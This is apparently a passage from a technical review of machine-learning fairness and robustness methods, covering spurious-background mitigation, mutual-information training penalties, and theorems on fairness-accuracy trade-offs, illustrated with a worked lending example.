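SAGE doesn't use subgroup labels, so it relies on the unwanted feature being visually obvious. In a check after training, about 94% of Waterbirds images had the most common background in their cluster. Clustering might not separate a subtler feature as cleanly.

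In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) assume instead that the unwanted feature is in the background. They mark which parts of 287 Waterbirds images show the bird, train a model to do the same for the rest, and paste the birds onto other backgrounds. This method could produce near-exact matched sets, but they use the new images as ordinary training examples and do not compare predictions within a set.

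Their method also works when the training data lacks the rare combinations, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Its worst-subgroup accuracy was then about 92%, while DFR fell from 90.7% to 15.1% and Group DRO from 82.2% to 27.6%. General-purpose models can also have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer prompted Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to ignore the background, and it scored 70.6% without any training on the dataset.

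Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes an image just enough to reverse the classifier's decision, then uses a teacher to determine whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the classifier was relying on the wrong feature, and the altered image becomes a new training example. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that this works even when the rare subgroup has no examples. The method uses the teacher's judgement instead of subgroup labels, so it depends on a teacher that does not make the same mistake as the classifier.

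In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared it with Group DRO, DFR and two other methods. It was the most consistently effective of the five and the only one that did not require subgroup labels. For most of their datasets, they deliberately used only 1,000 images for training and validation together, with two validation images in each rare subgroup. With so few images, they found it difficult to choose reliable settings for any method. Misclassifying one of those two images changes the subgroup's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points.

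## Do training penalties on this information work?

A consistency loss needs matched examples, which a bank rarely has for its applicants. The bank can instead estimate how much the model's predictions depend on the group across its training data, and add this to the training loss:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × information about the group

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss, is also in nats if it uses natural logarithms, so with λ = 1, removing one nat of dependence offsets a one-nat increase in prediction loss.

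This design goes back to the Prejudice Remover, which Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2011 and 2012. It penalises an estimate of I(Ŷ;Z), so it aims at demographic parity. According to *MIFair*, the original work did not explicitly test combinations of protected attributes, and Cho, Hwang and Suh extended the idea to equalized odds in 2020.

A simplified example shows how the weight works. Suppose the example lender can predict repayment perfectly, and its prediction loss is just its error rate. To narrow the gap between its approval rates of 60% and 40%, it has to refuse some repayers in group A and approve equally many defaulters in group B. A gap of Δ then costs an error rate of (0.2 − Δ)/2, and the decisions carry about Δ²/2 nats of information. The training loss is

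(0.2 − Δ)/2 + λΔ²/2

which is smallest at Δ = 1/(2λ) once λ is above 2.5. A weight of 5 leaves a gap of 10 percentage points, a weight of 10 leaves 5 points, and a weight of 50 leaves 1 point. The gap never quite closes, because the information shrinks with the square of the gap and the last few points hardly affect the loss. A penalty of λΔ on the gap itself would have no effect here below λ = 0.5 and would close the gap completely above it.

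The methods differ in what they penalise, and therefore in what a value of zero across the whole population would guarantee.

| Method | Penalised dependence | Guarantee at zero | What a training batch must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Group and representation | Demographic parity for every classifier that uses only R | Several people from each group |
| Xu | Group and prediction, given the true label | Separation for labels sampled from this model's scores | People with each combination of label and group |
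| *MIFair* | Group and a chosen benefit | The chosen requirement, for labels sampled from this model's scores | People from each group, or each combination of label and group |
| Lee and colleagues | Protected attributes and score (distance covariance) | Demographic parity for this model at every threshold | Enough pairs of people to compare |

### Penalties on the representation

A penalty on I(R;Z) offers the broadest protection, because the data-processing inequality extends it to every later classifier. Gupta and colleagues train an encoder to maximise

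I(Y;R|Z) − β [I(R;X) − c · I(R;X|Z)]

where β is the weight of the penalty. With c = 1, the expression in brackets equals I(R;Z).

The first term, I(Y;R|Z), rewards the representation R for information about the outcome Y that is still useful once the group Z is known. Using I(Y;R) instead would conflict with the penalty. In the lender example, group membership alone carries 0.020 nats of information about repayment, so I(Y;R) would reward an encoder for including it. In practice, the predictor used during training receives the group as well as R, so R does not need to supply it. On the Adult income data, both versions narrowed the gap between men and women, but I(Y;R|Z) reduced accuracy only slightly, while I(Y;R) reduced it more.

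Gupta and colleagues used c = 2 for their main results. With this doubled weight, the bracket becomes I(R;Z) − I(R;X|Z), which is no longer an upper bound on I(R;Z) and can even fall while I(R;Z) rises. Suppose one representation carries 0.02 nats about the group and 1 nat about differences within groups, while another carries 0.3 and 2 nats. The bracket is −0.98 for the first and −1.7 for the second. If both predict the label equally well, training favours the second, which reveals 15 times as much about the group.

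Gupta and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and on Heritage Health, which has records of about 51,000 patients. The task there is to predict an index of ten-year survival, and the protected attribute is age, divided into nine bands. Every method encoded each person as eight numbers, and a separate classifier then made predictions from those numbers.

They summarise each method by the area over its parity-accuracy curve. For each permitted gap, they take the method's best accuracy and subtract the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. They add up these differences over all gaps, then divide by the total for an ideal predictor that knows every true label and changes as few as possible to stay within the gap. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

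| Method | Adult, small neural network | Adult, random forest | Heritage Health, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.319 |
| MIFR | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.202 |
| CVIB | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | 0.155 | 0.089 | – |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.156 |

MIFR combines an adversary with a penalty on I(R;X), which discourages the encoder from keeping any information about the input, whether or not it concerns the group. CVIB penalises information without an adversary, but has to reconstruct the input. The last three methods are adversarial.

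The adversarial method LAFTR scored 0.235 on Adult when the later classifier was a logistic regression, but only 0.089 with a random forest. Gupta and colleagues' method scored nearly the same with both, although its score fell to 0.246 with a deeper neural network. This supports penalising the information itself instead of one adversary's success.

The area also depends on how many settings the researchers try, since each extra setting can only add to it. Gupta and colleagues tried about 30 settings each for their own method and MIFR, which makes that comparison even, but only 10 for LAFTR. They also drew the curves from test data, whereas a user has to choose a setting before seeing how it performs on new people. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the method often failed when its setting had to be chosen this way.

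### Count-based penalties on predictions

When a developer needs only one classifier, it is simpler to penalise the predictions. Xu penalises I(Ŷ;Z|Y), which is zero under separation. For each batch of training examples, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the model to get a vector of class probabilities for each person.
2. Divide the batch by true label.
3. For each label, average the probabilities within each group and across all the groups.
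4. Calculate the KL divergence from each group's average to the overall average for that label. Weight these by the groups' shares to get a Jensen-Shannon divergence, then average over the labels.
5. Calculate the gradients of the prediction loss and of this penalty, which show how each would change if the network's final features changed slightly. Divide each loss by the average size of its gradient.
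6. Multiply the prediction loss by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, add them, and update the model.

Suppose half of the applicants in a batch would repay, and group A makes up 60% of them. The average predicted probability of repayment among these repayers is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so the overall average is 0.82. The KL divergence from the overall average is 0.025 nats for group A and 0.042 nats for group B, and the weighted average is 0.032 nats. If the two groups' defaulters have the same average score, the penalty for the whole batch is 0.016 nats.

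Step 5 divides by the size of the gradient to keep the penalty from weakening near zero. In the simplified lender example, the slope of the information is Δ, so it is 20 times smaller at a gap of 1 point than at a gap of 20. Without the division, Xu's models on a census task covered a much narrower range of trade-offs and ranked the classes less accurately. The drawback is that λ no longer sets a fixed exchange rate between nats of prediction loss and nats of dependence.

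Because step 3 uses averages, the penalty measures the dependence of labels sampled from the scores, and it can be small even when the scores reveal a lot about group membership. Suppose a model gives every repayer in group A a score of 0.8 and every repayer in group B a score of 0.6. If the model moves all scores towards 0.5, so that 0.8 becomes 0.53 and 0.6 becomes 0.51, the gap in sampled approvals falls from 20 points to 2 and the information falls by a factor of more than 100. But a threshold of 0.52 would approve all the repayers in A and none of those in B.

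### Results for sampled and chosen labels

Xu compared the penalty with other methods on four datasets, each with two labels and two groups. The Bank task is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit, and the CelebA task is to predict whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The groups are defined by marital status in Bank, sex in CelebA and Adult, and race in COMPAS. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences between the groups in false-positive and false-negative rates.

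The next table gives the best accuracy and the best AUROC for each method with a gap of at most 1 percentage point when labels are sampled from the scores. The two results can come from different settings of the same method. AUROC measures how well the scores rank people, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Xu's accuracy | Xu's AUROC | Most accurate rival | Rival's accuracy | Rival's AUROC |
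|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 83.0% | 0.880 | Adversarial training | 88.1% | 0.518 |
| CelebA | 54.5% | 0.894 | InfoFair | 50.4% | 0.500 |
| Adult | 68.0% | 0.793 | Adversarial training | 72.5% | 0.599 |
| COMPAS | 54.6% | 0.697 | Fair Dummy | 52.9% | 0.688 |

InfoFair penalises a contrastive estimate of information. Fair Dummy trains the model so that an auditor cannot distinguish people's real groups from randomly drawn ones.

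Adversarial training beat Xu's penalty on accuracy for Bank and Adult, but its rankings were poor. About 88% of the clients in the Bank data did not open a deposit, so a model could reach that accuracy by predicting "no" for everyone. Xu's penalty had the best AUROC on all four datasets at this limit.

The low accuracy on CelebA is partly due to sampling. With a well-calibrated score of 0.7, choosing the more probable label is right 70% of the time, but sampling the label is right only 58% of the time. An accuracy of 54.5% alongside an AUROC of 0.894 also suggests that the penalty moved most scores towards the middle without changing their order much. Allowing a gap of 5 points raised the accuracy to 77.4%.

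On Adult, the penalty was useful only for very strict limits. An ordinary model without sex as an input had a gap of 1.2 points, an accuracy of 71.3% and an AUROC of 0.793. The best penalised models had an accuracy of 69.6% and an AUROC of 0.794 with a limit of 2 points, and the same 71.3% accuracy as the ordinary model with a limit of 5 points.

The advantage largely disappears when the model chooses a label with a threshold, as most lenders would. On CelebA, the only version of Xu's method with a gap of at most 2 points used λ = 1, which ignores the prediction loss. Its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 66.4% for adversarial training. On COMPAS, only λ = 1 met even a 5-point limit, with an accuracy of 50.2%, compared with 57.9% for Fair Dummy. On Adult, also with a 5-point limit, accuracy was 79.1% with the penalty and 79.0% for the ordinary model without sex as an input.

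Xu argues that thresholds can hide a dependence on group that remains in the scores, so rival methods may look fairer than they are. This is a good reason to examine the scores if other people will use them. But Xu's measure also compares average scores, so it does not establish that the scores are independent of group. For a lender that only approves or refuses applicants, these results give little reason to prefer the penalty to simpler methods.

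The census task has 20 occupations and nine racial groups, which many fairness methods cannot handle without modification. With I(Ŷ;Z|Y) limited to 0.005 nats, labels sampled from Xu's model and from FR-Train, an adversarial method, were each right 8.7% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Xu's AUROC was 0.600 and FR-Train's was 0.590, a difference smaller than the variation between test samples. The experiment shows that the penalty can be used on such a task, but not that it works better than an adversary.

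Xu also varied the batch size from 512 to 4,096 on this task and found similar trade-offs, with smoother curves for larger batches. The result at 512 is encouraging because a batch that size averages fewer than three people for each of the 180 combinations of occupation and group. However, the dataset has only 2,576 people, about 2,060 of them in each training sample, so the two largest batch sizes cover nearly the whole training sample.

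### Intersecting and rare groups

*MIFair* estimates its penalty in much the same way, by averaging the model's probabilities within each group. Its experiments on Adult combine sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, to form eight groups, the smallest of which make up about 2% of the data. To make sure every group was present, the researchers used the entire training set of 33,916 people as a single batch.

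The ordinary model's predictions had only 0.0037 nats of mutual information with the eight groups, yet the rates of positive predictions for some pairs of groups differed by more than 20 percentage points. These figures are compatible because 0.0037 nats allows a gap of up to 31 points between a group with a 2% share and one with a 48% share, by the formula for a pair of groups in an earlier section.

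The penalty for demographic parity brought all the gaps below 20 points at a weight of about 0.16. *MIFair* uses the 20-point limit because practitioners often consider it acceptable, although the example lender would also meet it. The penalty for equal opportunity, which compares only people with high incomes, needed a weight of about 13 to meet the same limit. Only a quarter of the people in the dataset have high incomes, so the estimates for small groups were less reliable, particularly for non-white people.

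Gains on one requirement did not carry over to the others. A penalty for unequal accuracy made the model about equally accurate for all eight groups, but it narrowed the gaps in positive predictions only slightly and widened some of the gaps among high earners.

On CelebA, the researchers formed four groups by combining sex with a label for whether the person looks chubby. They trained the model to predict smiling in one experiment and hair colour (blond, brown or black) in another. For hair colour, the strongest penalty removed 96% of the information about group membership and reduced accuracy by at most 9.1%. This is good evidence that the method works with more than two classes.

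CelebA has hundreds of times more non-chubby women than chubby women, and training on images usually requires small batches. If a group makes up 0.2% of the data, 82% of batches of 100 images and 14% of batches of 1,000 contain nobody from it. Those batches give no penalty for treating the group differently. If a batch has only one member of the group, the penalty uses that person's score as the group's average. Drawing equal numbers from every group avoids these problems, but the penalty then becomes the equally weighted JSD.

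### Do gains in nats reduce ordinary gaps?

*MIFair* also compares its penalty with one by Cho, Hwang and Suh that directly targets ordinary gaps. Their measure adds up the absolute differences between each group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. The comparison uses Adult with 20 groups based on sex and race. Penalty strength is relative to each method's maximum.

| Penalty and strength | Accuracy | Mutual information | Sum of gaps |
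|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 0.028 | 1.10 |
| *MIFair*, 0.5 | 83.4% | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| *MIFair*, 0.75 | 82.7% | 0.012 | 0.54 |
| *MIFair*, 0.9 | 78.8% | 0.0045 | 0.19 |
| Direct gap penalty, 0.5 | 76.0% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Direct gap penalty, 0.75 | 67.6% | 0.035 | 0.09 |
| Direct gap penalty, 0.9 | 60.2% | 0.0054 | 0.08 |

At strength 0.9, the two methods leave similar amounts of information, but the sum of gaps is more than twice as large for *MIFair*. The sum weights all groups equally, whereas mutual information gives tiny groups little weight. However, at the two higher strengths, models trained with the direct penalty are less accurate than a model that predicts a low income for everyone, which would be right 75% of the time.

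*MIFair* at penalty strength 0.5 has a much smaller sum of gaps than the ordinary model, but its predictions contain no less information about group membership. This is possible if the gaps shrank mainly for small groups, though it is odd for a method that penalises that information.

The 0.32 for the direct penalty cannot describe the same yes-or-no predictions as the 0.02 beside it. The unrounded sum is 0.021, so no two groups' rates differ by more than 2.1 percentage points. As before, only the part of the predictions that the groups do not share can carry information, so the predictions carry at most 0.021 × ln 2, or 0.015 nats. The paper may contain a misprint, or one measure may be computed from labels and the other from probabilities.

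### Choosing the strength with the JSD

A developer can also use one measure for training and another to decide when the penalty is strong enough. Lee and colleagues train with distance covariance, which measures whether people with more different protected attributes also tend to receive more different predictions. Like distance correlation, it is zero in the population only when predictions and protected attributes are independent. It works with exact ages as well as categories, and it responds to differences between whole score distributions, not just their averages.

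The penalty's values have no natural scale, so Lee and colleagues choose its weight by calculating the JSD between subgroups' predictions on validation data. They reject statistical tests of independence because in a large sample even a trivial dependence is statistically significant.

Two penalties were tested on the COMPAS rearrest data, with sex, four ethnic categories and exact age as protected attributes. The concatenated penalty treats the attributes as one vector. The joint penalty also counts dependence among the attributes. Age and ethnicity are related in these data, so the joint penalty cannot reach zero whatever the model predicts. To calculate the JSD, age was divided into three bands, giving 24 subgroups.

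| Weight λ | JSD, concatenated penalty | JSD, joint penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 80 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

With the joint penalty, the JSD stopped falling at around λ = 40 while the prediction error continued to rise, so a higher weight would have reduced accuracy without lowering the JSD further. Measuring the JSD can reveal this even when the penalty itself looks small.

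Part of the remaining 0.02 may be due to chance. With roughly 1,500 people in the validation set and 24 subgroups, the plug-in bias would be about 0.008 nats even for yes-or-no predictions, and larger for scores with more possible values.

Lee and colleagues chose λ = 25 for the concatenated penalty. On test data, the JSD fell from 0.188 to 0.030 and accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2%. A more ordinary measure, the share of variation in predictions that came from differences between subgroup averages, also fell, from 25% to 9%. Tests still rejected independence, which the researchers expected because they had not tried to remove all of the dependence.

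The second dataset has 100,000 French motor insurance policies, with sex and ten regions as protected attributes. The model predicted the number of claims without either attribute as an input. With the concatenated penalty, the JSD on test data fell from 0.028 to 0.002, and the prediction loss rose by less than 1%. The concatenated penalty gave more accurate predictions than the joint one at the same JSD, but on COMPAS the joint penalty did better at moderate weights, so neither is better in general.

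### The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) proposes a different divergence for the penalty. Its standard definition for two distributions P and Q is

CS(P,Q) = −ln [ (Σ_x P(x)Q(x))² / (Σ_x P(x)² · Σ_x Q(x)²) ]

with integrals replacing the sums for continuous scores. It is symmetric, and zero only when P and Q are the same. The paper argues that, for normal distributions, it gives a tighter bound than the KL divergence, the difference in averages or maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the score. The advantage is greatest when the distributions are far apart or have very different spreads.

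For example, for two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 10, the KL divergence is 47.2 nats in one direction and 1.8 in the other, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 1.6. A penalty that can reach 47 may overwhelm the prediction loss, so the smaller Cauchy-Schwarz value could make training more stable. The paper reports a more consistent trade-off between fairness and accuracy across settings than with standard penalties. The JSD also avoids this problem, since it can never exceed ln 2 for two groups.

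The ordering does not hold for every kind of distribution. For the example lender's approval rates of 60% and 40%, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 0.160, which is larger than the KL divergence of 0.081 nats.

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence also does not satisfy the data-processing inequality. Suppose the lender prints a random reference number from 1 to 100 on each approval letter, chosen independently of the group. The numbers contain no information about the group, so the mutual information stays at 0.020 nats, but the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence falls from 0.160 to 0.007. Ignoring the numbers raises it back to 0.160. A small value for a representation therefore does not limit the value for decisions based on it, so this divergence is better suited to penalising a model's final predictions.

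## What does removing the dependence cost in accuracy?

Most of the penalties in the previous section made models less accurate. Better training could recover some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. When two groups repay loans at different rates, approving them at the same rate forces a minimum number of mistakes.

### The minimum error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this by comparing each group's approval rate with its repayment rate, or base rate. If a lender made no mistakes, the two rates would be equal. Each mistake can move them apart by only one person, so the difference between them is at most the group's error rate. Let b_A and b_B be the base rates, and suppose the lender approves the same share p of both groups. Then

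Err_A + Err_B ≥ |b_A − p| + |p − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|

In the running example, the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.2, and at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The earlier lender with equal approval rates reaches the minimum total of 0.2, with 50 mistakes among the 500 applicants in each group. A lender that approved 60% of both groups could also reach it, but all the mistakes would be in group B, where 20% of applicants would get the wrong decision.

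The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can be small even if a minority group has a large error. If group B made up 5% of applicants and all the errors were in that group, a 20% error rate for group B would produce an overall error rate of only 1%.

In the journal version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) construct a randomized classifier to show that the bound is tight. They also extend the result to more than two groups, using a linear program to compute the minimum. For yes-or-no labels, the sum of the groups' error rates is smallest when the common approval rate equals the median base rate. With base rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the three error rates add up to at least 0.2.

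If the lender may keep a gap Δ between the groups' approval rates, the minimum falls by the same amount:

Err_A + Err_B ≥ |b_A − b_B| − Δ

A gap of 10 percentage points therefore halves the minimum in the running example.

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult income data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. They applied adversarial training to the last hidden layer and varied the adversary's weight. The table compares the results with the formula's minimum.

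| Adversary's weight | Gap Δ | Minimum sum of error rates | Actual sum | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 0.8% | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 8.4% | 28.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.5% | 29.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 36.0% | 20.1% |

Between the first and third rows, the minimum rises by almost 16 percentage points, but the actual sum rises by only 2. The theorem sets a minimum for total error, not for the extra error that fairness causes. An imperfect model already makes more mistakes than this minimum, so it can close much of the gap by making different mistakes instead of additional ones. In the last row, a much stronger adversary hardly narrowed the gap further but raised overall error by 3.5 points, an increase that the theorem does not explain.

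### A minimum in terms of information

The same argument works with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which connects the error rates to the information in a representation. Let JSD_Y be the equally weighted divergence between the two groups' true labels, and JSD_R the divergence between their representations. The square root of the JSD obeys the triangle inequality, so we can go from group A's labels to group B's labels through the predictions:

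√JSD_Y ≤ √JSD(Y_A,Ŷ_A) + √JSD(Ŷ_A,Ŷ_B) + √JSD(Ŷ_B,Y_B)

By the data-processing inequality, the middle term is at most √JSD_R. Each outer term compares a group's labels with its predictions. The JSD is at most ln 2 times the total variation distance, which for these two distributions is at most the group's error rate. Therefore

√JSD_Y − √JSD_R ≤ √(ln 2) · (√Err_A + √Err_B)

The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares. If JSD_R is no larger than JSD_Y, squaring both sides gives

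Err_A + Err_B ≥ (√JSD_Y − √JSD_R)² / (2 ln 2)

Zhao and Gordon write 2 in the denominator, which is equivalent if the divergences are in bits.

This bound is usually weak. Under exact parity, it gives a minimum of 1.5% for the running example, compared with 20% from the simpler argument. We can get a better result by keeping total variation distance and using Pinsker's inequality, which limits it to √(2 · JSD_R):

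Err_A + Err_B ≥ |b_A − b_B| − √(2 · JSD_R)

The groups in the example are the same size, so JSD_R equals I(R;Z).

| Information allowed in R | Minimum from total variation and Pinsker | Jensen-Shannon minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 0.001 nats | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.005 nats | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.020 nats | 0 | 0 |

Because of the square root, the first small allowance lowers the minimum the most. Allowing 0.005 nats, a quarter of the 0.020, halves the minimum.

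The Jensen-Shannon version can help when base rates are close to 0 or 1. Suppose 20% of one group and nobody in the other would repay, and R carries 0.03 nats of information about group membership. Pinsker's inequality allows a gap of 24 points, which is more than the 20-point difference in base rates, so the second formula gives no useful minimum for the error. The Jensen-Shannon formula gives a minimum of 0.7%.

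### Does a fair representation make accuracy equal?

Parity limits how accurate a lender can be, but it might at least make the lender equally accurate for both groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that

|Err_A − Err_B| ≤ n_A + n_B + TV(R_A,R_B) + D

Here n_A and n_B are the error rates of the best possible rule for each group, and TV(R_A,R_B) is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. D is how often the two best rules disagree, measured in whichever group gives the smaller value. If the representation is independent of the group, TV(R_A,R_B) is zero. Accuracy is then nearly equal for the two groups if the best rules make few errors and almost always agree.

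That condition is hard to meet when base rates differ. If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, but 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, then an error-free rule for one group must disagree with an error-free rule for the other on at least 20% of people. For any representation, the right-hand side is at least the difference in base rates. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee equal accuracy in the running example, although the lender with equal approval rates does achieve it.

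The Adult results show little sign of equal accuracy either. Men's and women's error rates differed by 11.5 points without an adversary, 10.6 with a weight of 5, and 11.2 with a weight of 50.

### Separation permits a perfect predictor

Separation allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates do, so it avoids this minimum. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, align the groups' representations separately among people with each true label. If the alignment is perfect, so that every classifier built on the representation satisfies separation, the gap in approval rates is

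Δ = |b_A − b_B| · |TPR − FPR|

where TPR is the share of repayers approved and FPR the share of defaulters approved. The gap is therefore never larger than the difference in base rates.

Zhao and colleagues write that the minimum error now vanishes. This is true for a perfect predictor, but the lender that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters has a gap of 12 points, so the formula still gives a minimum of 8%. Its actual error rates add up to 40%. Separation does not ensure accuracy either, because a lender that approves everyone satisfies it. The method therefore minimises the sum of the two error rates, 1 − TPR and FPR, which under separation is an upper limit on the error rate in each group.

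Xu asks how much a predictor can reveal about the true label for a given violation of separation. The chain rule relates the two quantities:

I(Ŷ;Y) + I(Ŷ;Z|Y) = I(Ŷ;(Y,Z))

The first term measures usefulness and the second measures the violation. Their sum can't exceed the information that the input and group together carry about the label and group. In the running example, this limit is 0.693 + 0.673 = 1.366 nats if the application reveals whether a person will repay.

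The identity does not imply a trade-off. If the sum is fixed, more information about the label means a smaller violation. The sum also varies between predictors. The lender with equal approval rates does worse than the perfect predictor on both measures, with 0.368 nats of information about the label compared with 0.693, and a violation of 0.055 nats compared with zero.

### Why the frontier is concave

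For each permitted violation, the frontier gives the largest achievable value of I(Ŷ;Y). Xu proves that it is concave if the lender can use revealed randomization. The lender draws a random number N for each applicant, uses it to choose between two predictors, and reveals N along with the decision. Since N is independent of everything else,

I((N,Ŷ);Y) = I(N;Y) + I(Ŷ;Y|N) = I(Ŷ;Y|N)

The right-hand side is the average usefulness of the two predictors, weighted by how often the lender uses each, and the average violation is calculated the same way. By changing the weights, the lender can reach every point on the straight line between the two predictors, so the frontier cannot fall below that line. Mixing two predictors is always enough to reach the frontier or come as close to it as desired.

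Concavity means that each further reduction in the violation, if equal in size, loses at least as much information as the one before. On the Bank data, Xu found that little information was lost until the violation was close to zero, where the loss became steep. The averages are exact only if the lender reveals N, because hiding it can reduce both quantities.

A predictor can have high I(Ŷ;Y) and low accuracy. A binary predictor that is always wrong has the maximum I(Ŷ;Y), because reversing its answers gives Y exactly.

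### When separation costs something

Suppose a credit check is right for 55% of repayers and 55% of defaulters in both groups, and the repayment rates are again 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. A lender that follows the check is right 55% of the time and satisfies separation. A lender that ignores the check, approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B is right 60% of the time but violates separation.

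| Lender | Accuracy | I(Ŷ;Y) | I(Ŷ;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the check | 55% | 0.005 nats | 0 |
| Uses only the group | 60% | 0.020 nats | 0.673 nats |
| Uses the check for 75% of applicants and the group for 25%, with revealed randomization | 56.25% | 0.009 nats | 0.168 nats |

Xu proves that in a case like this, a lender that satisfies perfect separation can do no better than one that doesn't use the group. The proof sets the group input to A for everyone, so the lender treats all applicants as if they were in group A. Among repayers, the credit check has the same distribution in both groups, so the modified predictor gives all repayers the same distribution of decisions that the original gave repayers in group A. By separation, the original gave repayers in group B that distribution too. The same holds for defaulters, so changing the group input leaves I(Ŷ;Y) unchanged.

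The theorem assumes that every combination of label and group can occur, and that the input reveals nothing about the group once the true label is known. The second assumption fails if the application includes an address that indicates ethnicity. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet this assumption, and suggests transforming the inputs first. Even when both assumptions hold, separation reduces accuracy only if the group adds useful information to the other inputs. It adds none when the application already reveals who will repay.

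Without these assumptions, a model can use the group to improve its predictions and still satisfy separation. If everyone in group A repays and everyone in group B defaults, a lender can use the group to predict repayment perfectly. No two people with the same label belong to different groups, so the violation is zero. The earlier coding test that gave men reversed results breaks the first assumption instead. There, a model that knows the candidate's gender can hire perfectly and satisfy separation.

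### The best representation under an information limit

A representation can preserve more than a yes-or-no decision does. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, look for the representation with the most information about the label when I(R;Z) may be at most ε. They also limit I(R;X), so that the representation is compressed. One of their upper bounds follows from the chain rule:

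I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;(Y,Z)) = I(R;Z) + I(R;Y|Z) ≤ ε + H(Y|Z)

In the running example, H(Y) is 0.693 nats and H(Y|Z) is 0.673. Under exact parity, a representation can therefore retain at most 0.673 nats of information about repayment. It must lose at least 0.020 nats, which is the legacy term I(Y;Z). Each nat of permitted dependence raises the upper bound on retained information by one nat. The paper proves that this bound is achievable when the label determines the group and the limit on I(R;X) is loose enough.

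The label does not determine the group in the running example, so the loss is larger. Suppose the encoder knows each applicant's group and whether they would repay, and sorts applicants into three categories:

| Category | Share of each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | All repay | All repay |
| 2 | 20% | All repay | All default |
| 3 | 40% | All default | All default |

The category is independent of the group and carries 0.555 nats of information about repayment, compared with 0.368 for the lender with equal approval rates. A tighter upper bound in the same paper is exactly 0.555 nats here, so no representation that satisfies exact parity can carry more. The whole loss comes from the second category, where the lender cannot distinguish group A's repayers from group B's defaulters.

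Adding the group recovers the lost information, because category and group together determine repayment. Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, prove that a representation independent of the group can always preserve all of H(Y|Z) when combined with the group, provided it can also carry enough irrelevant detail about the input.

Parity can reduce accuracy much more if the encoder does not know the group. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues give conditions under which a representation computed from X alone can be independent of the group only if it is also independent of X, which makes it useless. The running example meets these conditions if the application reveals only whether someone will repay. A lender that approves a larger share of repayers than of defaulters then always approves group A at a higher rate, so a lender can equalise approval rates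 only by ignoring the application.

| Permitted gap | Lowest overall error, group known | Lowest overall error, group unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 points | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 points | 5% | 25% |
| 20 points | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and Gordon's minimum holds in both columns, but only a lender that knows each applicant's group can reach it at every gap. A law that forbids using group membership in decisions can therefore greatly increase the accuracy lost to parity.

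In *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) enforce separation by requiring I(R;Z|Y) to be zero. They also apply the limit ε, described earlier, on changes in the groups' shares. For small ε, they approximate mutual information with a quadratic formula, and they solve the approximate problem exactly for two groups. In the running example, when the limit on compression isn't binding, the best representation carries about 12.5ε² nats of information about repayment and 0.5ε² nats about the group. With ε = 0.04, these values are 0.020 and 0.0008 nats.

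However, the paper assumes that the application and the group are related only through the true label, so every representation computed from the application already satisfies separation. The restriction on the representation comes from the limit on the groups' shares, so the result does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring separation.

### What if the labels are biased?

All of these calculations count a decision as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded label. Suppose that 60% of each group would really repay, but the records list a third of group B's repayers as defaulters. The recorded repayment rates are then 60% and 40%, as in the running example. A lender that reproduces the records has no recorded errors but wrongly refuses 20% of group B. If it instead approves exactly the people who would repay, it approves both groups at the same rate and makes no real errors, but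 its recorded error rate in group B is 20%, entirely because the records are wrong.

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that there are always ideal distributions on which the best classifier is also fair. They argue that researchers should measure accuracy on such data rather than on biased data. But the existence of an ideal distribution is not evidence that the recorded labels are wrong. If only 40% of group B would repay, approving 60% of the group means lending to some people who will default.

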